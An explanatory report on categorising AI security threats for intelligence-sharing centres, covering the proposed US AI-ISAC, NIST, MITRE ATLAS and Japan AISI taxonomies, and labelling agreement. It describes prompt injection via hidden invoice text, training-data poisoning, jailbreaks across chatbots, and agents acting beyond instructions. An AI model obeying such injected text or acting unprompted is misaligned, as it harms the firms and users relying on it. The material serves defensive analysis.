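# How AI security threats are categorised for threat intelligence sharing

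## What threat-sharing centres do and why AI raises a question of scope

Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, meant to help others defend themselves. Companies and public bodies exchange it because attackers reuse methods that work. A gang that has robbed one firm by email will usually try a similar email on the next. In the United States, much of this exchange happens through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), member organisations that collect, analyse and pass on threat information, usually for one industry. In July 2025 the US government proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence. The phrase "AI security threat" can mean an attack on an AI system, theft of or tampering with its training data, or ordinary hacking by someone who uses AI as a tool. Whoever sets up the centre has to decide which of these it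 will handle.

### How an ISAC works

According to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*, a presidential directive of 22 May 1998 authorised each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own ISAC. Critical infrastructure means the services a country cannot easily do without, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. The trade outlet HSToday reports that the first ISAC opened in 1999 and that a handful of ISACs formed a coordinating council in 2003. The council, called the National Council of ISACs, had 28 member organisations in 2026.

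An ISAC is a private body, usually a nonprofit, that serves one sector, such as banking, health care or carmaking. It is governed by its members, the firms and public bodies that own or run the sector's facilities. Most centres cover physical dangers as well as computer attacks. Members report what they have seen on their own networks and receive warnings, analysis and advice on setting up their defences. NIST, the US government's standards institute, observed in its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016) that many organisations use indicators (the technical traces of an attack) without producing any, and that those producing them tend to have more advanced security teams.

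NIST noted that firms in the same sector often face attackers who use common methods against the same types of systems and information. This is a practical reason to share threat information by industry, since a warning from one bank is likely to be useful to another bank and much less likely to be useful to a dam operator.

### One phishing email and the words for its parts

A scenario in the guide shows what members exchange. A criminal group finds the published attendee list of a financial conference and picks out people who work in corporate accounting, because some of them can authorise payments. It sends them phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving something away or opening something harmful. The emails carry malware that the group hopes to use to take over machines and accounts and send money abroad. One company spots the emails, investigates, and finds that every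 employee who received one had attended the same conference six months earlier.

Security teams describe such a case in a fixed vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can use | A bug in the program that opens the attachment, or a payment rule that lets one clerk release funds alone |
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems | The phishing campaign, even before anyone has opened an email |
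| Incident | An event that has actually compromised a system or put it in immediate danger | A clerk opens the attachment and the malware runs |
| Indicator of compromise | An observable trace that suggests an attack has happened | The sender's address, the subject line, the attachment's digital fingerprint, the address of the server that the malware contacts |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | A description of how the attacker works, at three levels of detail | Tactic: get a first foothold. Technique: email malware to staff who can authorise payments. Procedure: choose them from a conference attendee list |

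NIST uses "threat" for the danger and "threat actor" for the gang, though in everyday speech the gang itself is "the threat". It also uses "indicator" slightly more broadly than the table does, to include signs that an attack is imminent or under way.

The last two rows of the table help a defender in different ways. Software can match an indicator without human help. For example, a mail filter that has the attachment's fingerprint will block every identical copy. But the gang can alter the file or register a new address in minutes, and then the old indicator catches nothing. A description of the method stays useful for longer because methods are harder to change, but a person has to read it and decide what to do. The most useful finding in the conference case was of this kind. An investigator had to ask what the recipients had in common, which no single email revealed, and learned from the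 answer which other companies to warn.

### How the report reaches other members

In the NIST scenario, the companies had no standing organisation to turn to. The first victim rang the conference organisers and other firms that had attended. They held a conference call and then kept in touch through an informal email list. This worked, but someone had to find the telephone numbers during the attack. ISAC members avoid that step because the contacts, confidentiality rules and communication channel are already in place.

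If the victim of the same email belongs to an ISAC, its security team typically removes personal and confidential details and posts the rest to the members' forum, including sender addresses, web links and a sample of the malware. Another member may have better analysts. In a second NIST scenario, one such company analyses a sample that a fellow member posted, identifies the servers the attackers control, and posts the result for everyone. The centre's staff compare the report with others they hold and send out an alert. Members load the indicators into their filters and firewalls, then search old mail and network logs for earlier attacks they missed. Some find new indicators this way and share those too. There has to be a way to withdraw indicators that turn out to be wrong, or members will go on blocking harmless websites.

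Centres also share reports outside their own sectors. The National Council of ISACs' *About NCI* page lists daily and weekly calls between the centres' operations rooms, daily reports, requests for information, monthly meetings and joint exercises. Hospitals can therefore learn of a campaign against accountants in banks that might also target their own accountants. Government agencies receive reports and send their own. In one of the NIST scenarios, the federal computer emergency team passes on new indicators from affected companies after removing the companies' names.

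The purpose of threat sharing, in a phrase NIST borrowed from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". In one scenario in NIST's guide, a retailer loses millions of card numbers and tells its customers about the theft, but gives no details of how the attackers got in. Within weeks, several other retailers fall to the same methods. NIST composed its scenarios as illustrations, so they explain how sharing can help but don't measure how often it does. They show that a warning helps only if the recipient runs a system similar enough to the victim's for the warning to apply, and is able to act on it.

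### The proposal for an AI-ISAC

The idea of a centre for AI comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025 (full text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Under the heading "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", the plan recommends that the government establish "an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC)". The centre would help the country's critical infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House. The one-sentence recommendation does not define an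 AI-security threat or list the centre's members.

Two related recommendations call for DHS to issue guidance to private companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and for federal agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know of with the private sector, through existing channels for software vulnerabilities where possible. Neither recommendation assigns its task to the AI-ISAC by name, though such a centre could easily end up doing both.

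The surrounding text suggests more than one reading of what the drafters had in mind. They began with AI's growing skill at programming, which makes it useful for "both cyber offense and defense". A few lines later they mentioned attacks on AI systems themselves, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from to change how it behaves. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a trained model go wrong. The next part of the plan treats data poisoning as one class of "adversarial inputs", so the categories change within two pages.

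The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a specific technology rather than an infrastructure sector, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted in February 2026. The publication took this to reflect a government view that AI security cuts across all sectors. Some people would prefer to make AI a sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to do so, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. If the government agreed, an AI-ISAC could look much like the older centres, with AI companies as its members. A centre for all sectors would have more varied members, such as hospitals and power companies, which might have only their use of AI products in common.

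### Where the proposal stands

The fullest public account of progress on the AI information-sharing centre dates from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, spoke at an industry conference in Washington. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through the government and that "a couple of different options" were still open. He knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he also stressed the balance between government and industry leadership, and did not want to build something too similar to what private companies might already have. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted to get the design right the first time, so that industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group" later.

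At the end of November 2026 the AI-ISAC still appeared to be a proposal, with no public announcement of a launch. Meanwhile the administration had given related work to other bodies. In July it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on software vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Part of its agenda also comes close to the work of an ISAC. On 12 November the agenda included ways to encourage banks,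 energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026).

The offices that were supposed to build the AI-ISAC have meanwhile lost influence. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. On 19 November, news broke that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leaving the government after clashes with other officials over AI security, as Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. These developments don't cancel the proposal, but they make it harder to say who would now settle the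 question that the Action Plan left open.

### Three categories, and why choosing among them sets the remit

To return to the accounting department, suppose the company now uses an AI model to read incoming invoices and approve the small ones.

An attacker emails an invoice with hidden text that instructs an AI model to approve it, and the model does. The email arrived by the normal route, and the model had permission to approve payments. The attacker used a flaw in the model, which is a weakness in how a trained model behaves that can be exploited through its inputs without breaking into a computer.

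An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the data used to train the company's spam filter. The filter learns from messages that staff have marked as safe or unsafe. If the attacker slips in a few hundred fraudulent invoices marked "safe", the filter learns to let that kind of message through. A thief who copied the whole collection of messages would also be attacking the training data, but to get its contents, and the filter would be unaffected.

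In the third case, the gang from the conference uses a chatbot to write fluent, personal phishing emails to two hundred accountants in an afternoon. The company's AI systems are not involved. This is an AI-enabled attack, meaning a conventional cyberattack in which the attacker uses AI as a tool.

A centre's remit is the set of threats, members and activities it is responsible for, and how a threat is categorised largely determines all three. A flaw in a model mainly concerns the developer, which can retrain the model, and customers, who need to restrict what it may do in the meantime. A centre for such flaws needs to have AI developers as members and employ people who can reproduce a model's misbehaviour. A warning about poisoned data is useful to everyone who trained on that data, and they may have no industry in common. AI-enabled attacks can hit anyone who uses email. The defences against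 them are largely the same as for earlier attacks, and existing centres already circulate reports of such attacks, which is why IT-ISAC, in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, objected that a new body was unnecessary.

Descriptions of the AI-ISAC so far disagree about its scope. Cybersecurity Dive called it a centre "for the AI industry" and expected its warnings to cover sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. The first two are AI-enabled attacks and the third is a type of flaw, but the list omits poisoning. Nextgov expected a channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports "tied to AI systems", which could include nearly everything. The Action Plan mentions poisoning in its preamble and gives infrastructure operators, not AI developers, as the audience. If a water company received an email that a gang had written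 with a chatbot, it could not tell from any of these descriptions whether the email fell within the AI-ISAC's scope.

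## The rules by which AI threats are sorted

The water company's email is easy to classify as an AI-enabled attack. Other cases are harder because two of the three categories, "flaw in a model" and "poisoning or theft of training data", describe the attacker's target, while "AI-enabled attack" describes the attacker's tool. Every attack has both a target and a tool, so one attack can fall into two categories.

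The attacker who hid text in the invoice may have typed the instruction by hand, or may have asked a chatbot for fifty versions and sent the most convincing one. In the second case, the fraud both exploits a flaw in a model and uses AI as a tool. A centre could avoid this overlap by reserving "AI-enabled" for attacks on ordinary systems, but then its records would no longer show that the attacker had used a chatbot. It can keep that information by asking two yes-or-no questions, first whether an AI system was the target and then whether the attacker used AI. Ordinary phishing gets two noes, the water company's email gets a no and a yes, the hand-typed version of the invoice gets a yes and a no, and the chatbot version gets two yeses.

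The categories of model and training data also overlap, since people usually poison data in order to change a model. Once the spam filter has learned from the mislabelled invoices, it has a weakness that the attacker can exploit by sending the right sort of message, which fits the definition of a flaw in a model. The two differ in when the attacker acted, which is a third sorting question.

### Five questions about an attack

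NIST publishes the most detailed set of sorting questions in its report AI 100-2, which covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by five criteria. The table applies them to two attacks on the accounting department.

| Question | Possible answers | Hidden text in an invoice | Mislabelled invoices in the spam filter's data |
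|---|---|---|---|
| What type of AI system is it? | Predictive (it sorts or scores things) or generative (it produces text, images and so on) | Generative | Predictive |
| At what stage of the model's life does the attack happen? | Training or deployment | Deployment | Training |
| What is the goal? | Disrupt the service, make it misperform, extract restricted information, or get around limits on its use | Make it misperform | Make it misperform |
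| What can the attacker control? | For example the training data, the labels on that data, the model, its source code or the documents it reads | A document that the model reads | Some of the training data and its labels |
| What does the attacker know? | Everything about the system, part of it, or next to nothing | Perhaps only that a model reads the invoices | Perhaps only that the filter learns from marked messages |

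The two attacks have the same goal but differ on nearly everything else, so a centre that sorts by goal would file them together. Sorting by stage would separate them, which is more helpful for deciding whom to warn, since poisoned data and hidden text endanger different organisations. Asking what the attacker must control also helps show who is exposed, because an attack that needs only the ability to send a document threatens far more organisations than one that needs access to the source code.

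None of the five questions concerns the attacker's tools, so the attack goes in the same place in NIST's taxonomy whether a person or a chatbot wrote the hidden text.

Vassilev and colleagues put attackers' goals at the top of their index and give each attack an identifier. Security staff call the protection of secrets "confidentiality", but the index uses "privacy", the usual word among machine learning researchers, for attacks that reveal a model's training data or the model itself. The fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative systems. It covers attempts to get past the owner's technical restrictions, whatever the attacker then wants to do. For example, NIST's taxonomy covers tricking a chatbot into writing a phishing email it would normally refuse to write, but not the phishing itself.

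Identifiers let two organisations refer to the same attack even if they describe it in different words. In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev also listed compliance-checking software among the things the index would make easier. Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, has one number, NISTAML.018, under all four goals for generative systems. But model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself instead of its data, has three numbers, depending on whether it appears under availability, integrity or supply chain attacks. A centre that searched its records for only one of the three could miss most of its reports on model poisoning. "Supply chain" is also an odd heading to find beside the goals, since it describes a route into the system. Some of these oddities may be unintended, since Vassilev and colleagues' page on the NIST website has carried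 a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

The taxonomy leaves out two large groups of events. The first is attacks that resemble ordinary hacking, such as a break-in at the company that hosts the model. Many AI systems are vulnerable to these attacks, but Vassilev and colleagues leave them to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The second is failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

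On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions. It adds a separate index of attacks on agents and refers to AI as "SI", for super intelligence. Comments are open until 18 December. A centre that adopted NIST's identifiers now would therefore need a plan for translating old reports.

### Sorting by the steps of an attack

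A security team investigating an attack usually wants to know what the attacker did first and is likely to do next. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods used to attack AI systems, suits that purpose. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue for ordinary computer systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that conventional security models remain essential but do not fully cover the routes of attack that AI opens up.

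ATLAS is a matrix. Each column is a tactic, which is the attacker's aim at one point in the operation, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that aim. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques, and the catalogue also contains defensive measures and case studies. An attack normally gets a series of labels, one for each step. These steps are stages of the attack, unlike NIST's stages, which are periods in the model's life. An intruder could go through half a dozen ATLAS tactics while the model remained in NIST's deployment stage.

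ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies as of November. A February 2026 release added techniques involving agents, and MITRE announced further techniques and case studies in May. Frequent updates can help the catalogue keep up with attackers, but reports from different months are hard to compare unless each one records the version used. An analyst who found no fitting entry in September 2025 might have found one in November.

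The September 2025 release also introduced a "maturity" label for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE uses the lowest level, "feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. The label helps members with limited time deal first with methods that criminals already use. NIST's identifiers do not include this information.

ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so most AI-enabled attacks on ordinary systems are left to ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A centre that covered all three categories would probably need both catalogues. It would also need a rule for choosing between them, because ATT&CK now includes some techniques of both kinds.

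### Sorting by the part of the system

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government-backed body, starts from the place where the attacker intervenes. Its original list had eleven types of attack, lettered A to K, and Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, drew them on a diagram of an AI system to show where each one strikes. The second edition, Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), has twelve types, which it divides among four "attack surfaces":

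- Training: model poisoning and data poisoning.
- The model itself: code injection, post-training manipulation and side-channel attacks, which exploit the hardware a model runs on, for example by reading its memory.
- Input: evasion (inputs crafted to make the model go wrong), inputs that waste computing power, prompt injection and knowledge poisoning.
- Output: model extraction, gathering information about training or reference data, and prompt stealing.

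Two types now have broader names. "Adversarial fine-tuning" became "post-training model manipulation", and "Rowhammer", the name of one attack on memory chips, became "side-channel". The twelfth type, knowledge poisoning, is new. The attacker plants false material in the documents that a model consults while answering, such as a company's payment rules. This differs from data poisoning because the model's training data stays clean. The closest entry in NIST's taxonomy is probably indirect prompt injection, which also depends on changing outside material that the model reads. A member who searched a shared database for "poisoning" could find attacks that need different repairs, since correcting a document may take minutes but a poisoned model may need retraining.

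The guide separates the method of attack from its effects and lists fifteen effects. Prompt injection can lead to nine of them, including leaked data, bypassed safeguards, corrupted internal data and a system that refuses legitimate requests. A centre that sorted reports by effect would spread its prompt injection reports across nine headings. Sorting by method keeps them together but groups minor incidents with serious ones, so it would help to record both method and effect.

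Japan AISI and NIST differ in how they categorise attacks that fit more than one heading. Model poisoning, for example, can happen during training or by altering a finished model. Japan AISI's overview diagram shows it on both surfaces, but the detailed tables put it under training, its "primary" surface. NIST lists such an attack under every goal it can serve. Multiple listing preserves more information, but the counts under the headings then add up to more than the number of attacks. A "primary" rule avoids this double counting, provided that everyone picks the same primary heading.

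The Japanese guide and NIST's taxonomy both distinguish thefts of AI assets by method. Both include model extraction, in which someone copies a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Japan AISI explicitly excludes stealing the same model by breaking in through a flaw in a network device, because the thief never touches the model's training, inputs or outputs. The same reasoning excludes copying the accounting department's collection of emails from a server. A centre might want a single category for the theft of training data, since the victim loses the same thing whatever the method, but neither document has one.

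### Sorting by what the defender has to do

NIST's other scheme, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It divides the defender's work into three focus areas. "Secure" means protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, "Defend" means using AI to improve its defences, and "Thwart" means countering attacks that others carry out with AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives a power grid's use of AI to balance loads as an example of what falls under "Secure".

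NIST draws its three areas, "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart", as overlapping circles. One system can fall under all three. Buying a better spam filter for the accounting department comes under "Defend", because the filter is part of the department's defences. The filter is also an AI system that someone can poison, which comes under "Secure", and it has to catch emails that criminals write with chatbots, which comes under "Thwart". This overlap causes no trouble in a planning document, where one purchase can serve several purposes. The areas would cause more trouble in an incident database, because "Defend" does not describe a threat and "Secure" does not distinguish a poisoned filter from a misled invoice reader.

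The Profile is still a preliminary draft from December 2025. In *AI Meets NIST CSF 2.0*, the security consultancy Tevora expected a fuller draft in summer 2026, but none appears to be public yet. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public meeting in April, reports more than 1,400 comments and proposes two changes relevant to a centre's remit.

One change is to drop the priority levels that the draft attached to each security task. NIST argued that priorities can work well within a single sector, but that a profile for a technology has a much more varied audience, whose members would not agree on what comes first. An AI-ISAC for all infrastructure sectors would have the same difficulty deciding which alerts to mark as urgent.

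The other change concerns tasks for which AI makes no practical difference. The draft marked these tasks "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters found this vague, and NIST now prefers to state that it identified no considerations specific to AI. NIST's example is that encrypting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is no different from encrypting other stored data. This suggests that a centre could also sort threats by whether AI changes what the recipient of a warning should do. If it does not, an existing ISAC can probably send the warning just as well.

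### Sorting what has happened from what could happen

A sharing centre has to record attacks that have happened, as well as the possible attacks listed in the schemes so far. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, designed a taxonomy for that purpose after calls with twelve specialists in AI security testing, the security industry, governance and market oversight. They asked each for a "wish list" of what a report should contain. ETSI, a European standards body, has since chosen the taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard.

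The main division is between a vulnerability and an incident, as in ordinary cybersecurity. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and one incident can depend on several vulnerabilities, so Bieringer and colleagues give each its own record and link the two. If ten companies use the same invoice-reading model and three of them pay fraudulent invoices, the result is one vulnerability record and three incident records. The vulnerability record also includes where in the supply chain the weakness arose, so the centre knows to warn the other seven companies.

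Their definition of an AI security incident has two parts. Something must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and this must lead to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The fraudulent payment meets both parts. A poisoned spam filter that nobody has exploited has a vulnerability but has not yet caused an incident. The water company's phishing email fails the first part because it affected no AI system.

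Requiring harm keeps the incident list short but excludes near misses. If an alert clerk had stopped the payment, the case would not have counted as an incident under this definition, though other companies would have wanted the warning just as much. A centre could still circulate it as a vulnerability report.

The definition does not mention an attacker, although Bieringer and colleagues distinguish security incidents from ethical ones by whether an attacker is present. This distinction matters more now that AI agents sometimes break rules without being prompted to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses a separate term, "SI control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take.

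Existing databases divide AI threats differently. Five of the nine that Bieringer and colleagues compared in July 2026 cover both attacks on AI and the offensive use of AI. The nine include the AI Incident Database and the vulnerability database AVID. The table below compares the schemes themselves. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises existing frameworks for each covering "only slices" of the subject, and the table's last column supports this.

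| Scheme | What it sorts | Main sorting question | Top-level groups | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks on AI systems | What is the attacker's goal? | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse, supply chain | Ordinary break-ins, AI-enabled attacks, accidents |
| ATLAS, by MITRE | Methods of attacking AI systems | What is the attacker trying to do at this step? | Tactics (16 in November 2025) | Most AI-enabled attacks on ordinary systems, which belong in ATT&CK |
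| Guide by Japan AISI | Attacks on AI systems | Which part of the system does the attacker work through? | Training, model, input, output | Ordinary break-ins, AI-enabled attacks |
| Cyber AI Profile, by NIST | Defensive work | What role does AI play for the defender? | Secure, Defend, Thwart | A catalogue of attack methods |
| Reporting taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues | Reports | Is this a weakness or an event? | Vulnerability, incident | AI-enabled attacks on ordinary systems; near misses, as incidents |

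### Testing whether people choose the same label

A scheme can fail in use if two analysts label the same report differently. Members would then miss warnings, and the centre's statistics would depend on which analyst was on duty. The usual test is to have two people label the same reports separately and count how often they agree.

A raw count flatters the scheme, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic dating from 1960, corrects for this:

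kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose that two analysts at a centre, Ana and Ben, each sort the same 100 reports into the three categories. The figures are invented.

| | Ben: flaw in a model | Ben: training data | Ben: AI-enabled | Ana's total |
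|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: flaw in a model | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Ana: training data | 6 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Ana: AI-enabled | 4 | 2 | 24 | 30 |
| Ben's total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on the 40 + 12 + 24 = 76 reports on the diagonal, so observed agreement is 0.76. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same totals but assigned labels at random. Both would choose "flaw in a model" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the reports, "training data" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and "AI-enabled" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which adds up to 0.38. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.61. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect".

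Half of Ana and Ben's 24 disagreements in the table are between "flaw in a model" and "training data", so the rules probably need an instruction for model flaws caused by poisoned training data.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose the centre's reports are mostly phishing, and each analyst labels 90 of 100 as AI-enabled and 10 as flaws. They agree on 84 AI-enabled reports and 4 flaws, which is 88 per cent agreement. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent (0.81 + 0.01), so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. The analysts mostly agree about the phishing but often disagree about the rare reports, which may be the ones the centre was set up to find.

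There appear to be no published test results for the three-way division, or for the categories of NIST, MITRE or Japan AISI. The closest evidence comes from Bieringer and colleagues, who tested their own taxonomy and found that different coders consistently identified similar topics. Other studies of AI incidents use different labels but give some idea of what makes labelling easy or hard.

Consequences seem easier to label than causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) checked the labels on 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children and found acceptable agreement on the type of harm, but only moderate agreement on how the AI system had failed. One likely reason is that outsiders can see the harm, while the cause may be known only inside the company. Still, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted service failures by root cause and reached a kappa of 0.89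 on a sample of 31, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.75 to 1.00. The engineers had first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of their incidents, discussed the disagreements and rewritten the rules. A centre could do the same before it opened.

People can agree well overall when sorting items into categories but poorly on one category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people sorted responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories with an overall kappa of 0.76, but the kappa was 0.17 for the subcategory on protections against conflicts of interest. A language model agreed with each of them better than they agreed with each other, at 0.84 and 0.88. Bieringer and colleagues had found models such as ChatGPT to be of limited use for tagging incidents, so how well language models classify incidents and responses may depend on the model and the task.

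Even the highest agreement score can hide classes that mix mechanism with consequence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that an engineer given only the definitions of six classes matched the author's labels on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Each fitted one class by its mechanism, the model's invention, and another by its consequence, legal liability. Both people happened to choose the consequence, but a third might not have. Twenty matches are also weak evidence of reliable labelling, because two people who disagreed on one case in ten would still match on all 20 about one time in eight.

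When labellers keep disagreeing, merging categories may help, as Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* did with prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Merging increases agreement but loses detail. It makes sense only if members would respond to both threats in much the same way, or if a second label preserves the difference.

Consistent labels also make it possible to check experts' priorities against recorded incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of threats to language model applications with a ranking based on incidents. Prompt injection came first in the expert ranking but twelfth in the incident ranking, while the deliberate use of language models as weapons came seventeenth and eighth respectively. A version of kappa for rankings gave 0.20, with a 90 per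 cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data cannot rule out agreement no better than chance. The incident ranking is also very uncertain, and three of the twenty threats could not be measured from incidents. Still, a centre that based its remit on the expert list alone could give AI-enabled attacks less attention than its members' reports would justify.

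## Flaws in models

A centre that covers flaws in models can expect reports of three main kinds: evasion, prompt injection and jailbreaks. They differ in who supplies the harmful input and who suffers from it, so the centre needs to warn different people about each.

In evasion, the attacker fools a model that recognises or sorts things, and whoever relies on the model's output bears the loss. A fraudster might reword a fake invoice until the spam filter scores it as safe, though an accountant would see no real difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) mentions image and voice recognition systems that researchers fooled with changes too small for people to notice.

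Prompt injection affects language models. The company's invoice reader receives one run of text containing both the invoice and the instructions about which invoices it may approve. According to GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Anyone who can get text to the model through an email, a document or a web page can therefore try to direct it. In a laboratory demonstration in November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, without triggering a request for approval. Meta has since fixed the weaknesses NebuSec described, according to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*.

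In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who might get a chatbot to write a phishing email. This doesn't directly harm the user or the developer. The victim is whoever receives the email, if the user sends it.

### Why developers cannot repair a model like a program

A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty lines of code, then release a new version and confirm that the attack no longer works. When the invoice reader mistakes an invoice for an order, there are no such lines to correct, because the model's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Musser and colleagues traced such flaws to a complex interaction between the training data and the training method, which makes the flaws hard to predict before training. They are also hard to find afterwards, because testers cannot try every input.

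Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same hidden text may work on one occasion and fail on the next. If it works on average once in 50 attempts, a criminal who sends a thousand invoices containing it can expect about twenty payments. But a tester who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no success, and may dismiss the report as false.

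The developer can retrain the model, but Musser and colleagues warned that this can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and may not be feasible. Even if retraining cut the attack's success rate to one in 500, an attacker who sent a thousand invoices would still have an 86 per cent chance of at least one payment. A safeguard outside the model may be more dependable. If a clerk has to confirm every payment, the hidden text cannot move money by itself, even when the model follows it.

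Unlike a bug in code, which affects only the products that contain the code, a flaw in a model can turn up in products that rival companies built separately. This is probably because the companies train their models on similar data by similar methods.

### One report, from finder to users

Security researchers usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the supplier privately and allows time for a fix, and then they publish the details so that users can protect themselves. If a flaw affects many suppliers, a neutral coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a CISA-sponsored body at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for decades.

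In early 2025 CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks, found by different researchers, that each worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of the eight. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the case on 25 April as *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211. Most of the developers therefore had 50 days' notice, but X had only 17.

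DeepSeek is the only developer with a statement in the note. On 27 March it replied that it considered the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by one jailbreak and "unknown" for the other, and the other six developers as "unknown" for both. Elsewhere in the note, however, it credits "various affected vendors" with providing statements and changing their services. CERT/CC also lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected product but has no vendor entry for Microsoft.

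Customers learned from the note that the weakness existed, but it gives no affected versions, no way to check whether a service is still vulnerable and no steps for customers to take. Firms that had built a public service, such as a help desk, on one of these models probably had the most reason to worry, and they could not tell whether their service had inherited the weakness.

### Where the ordinary process breaks down

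Some attacks on language models go through the same process without much trouble. The table compares the jailbreaks with two prompt injection flaws that GCVE has recorded. One is in the software development platform GitLab and is listed in GCVE's *CWE 1427*. The other is in a set of Amazon tools for building AI agents.

| | Jailbreaks in eight chatbots | GitLab | Amazon Strands Agents Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
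| Identifier | VU#667211 | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2026-78379 |
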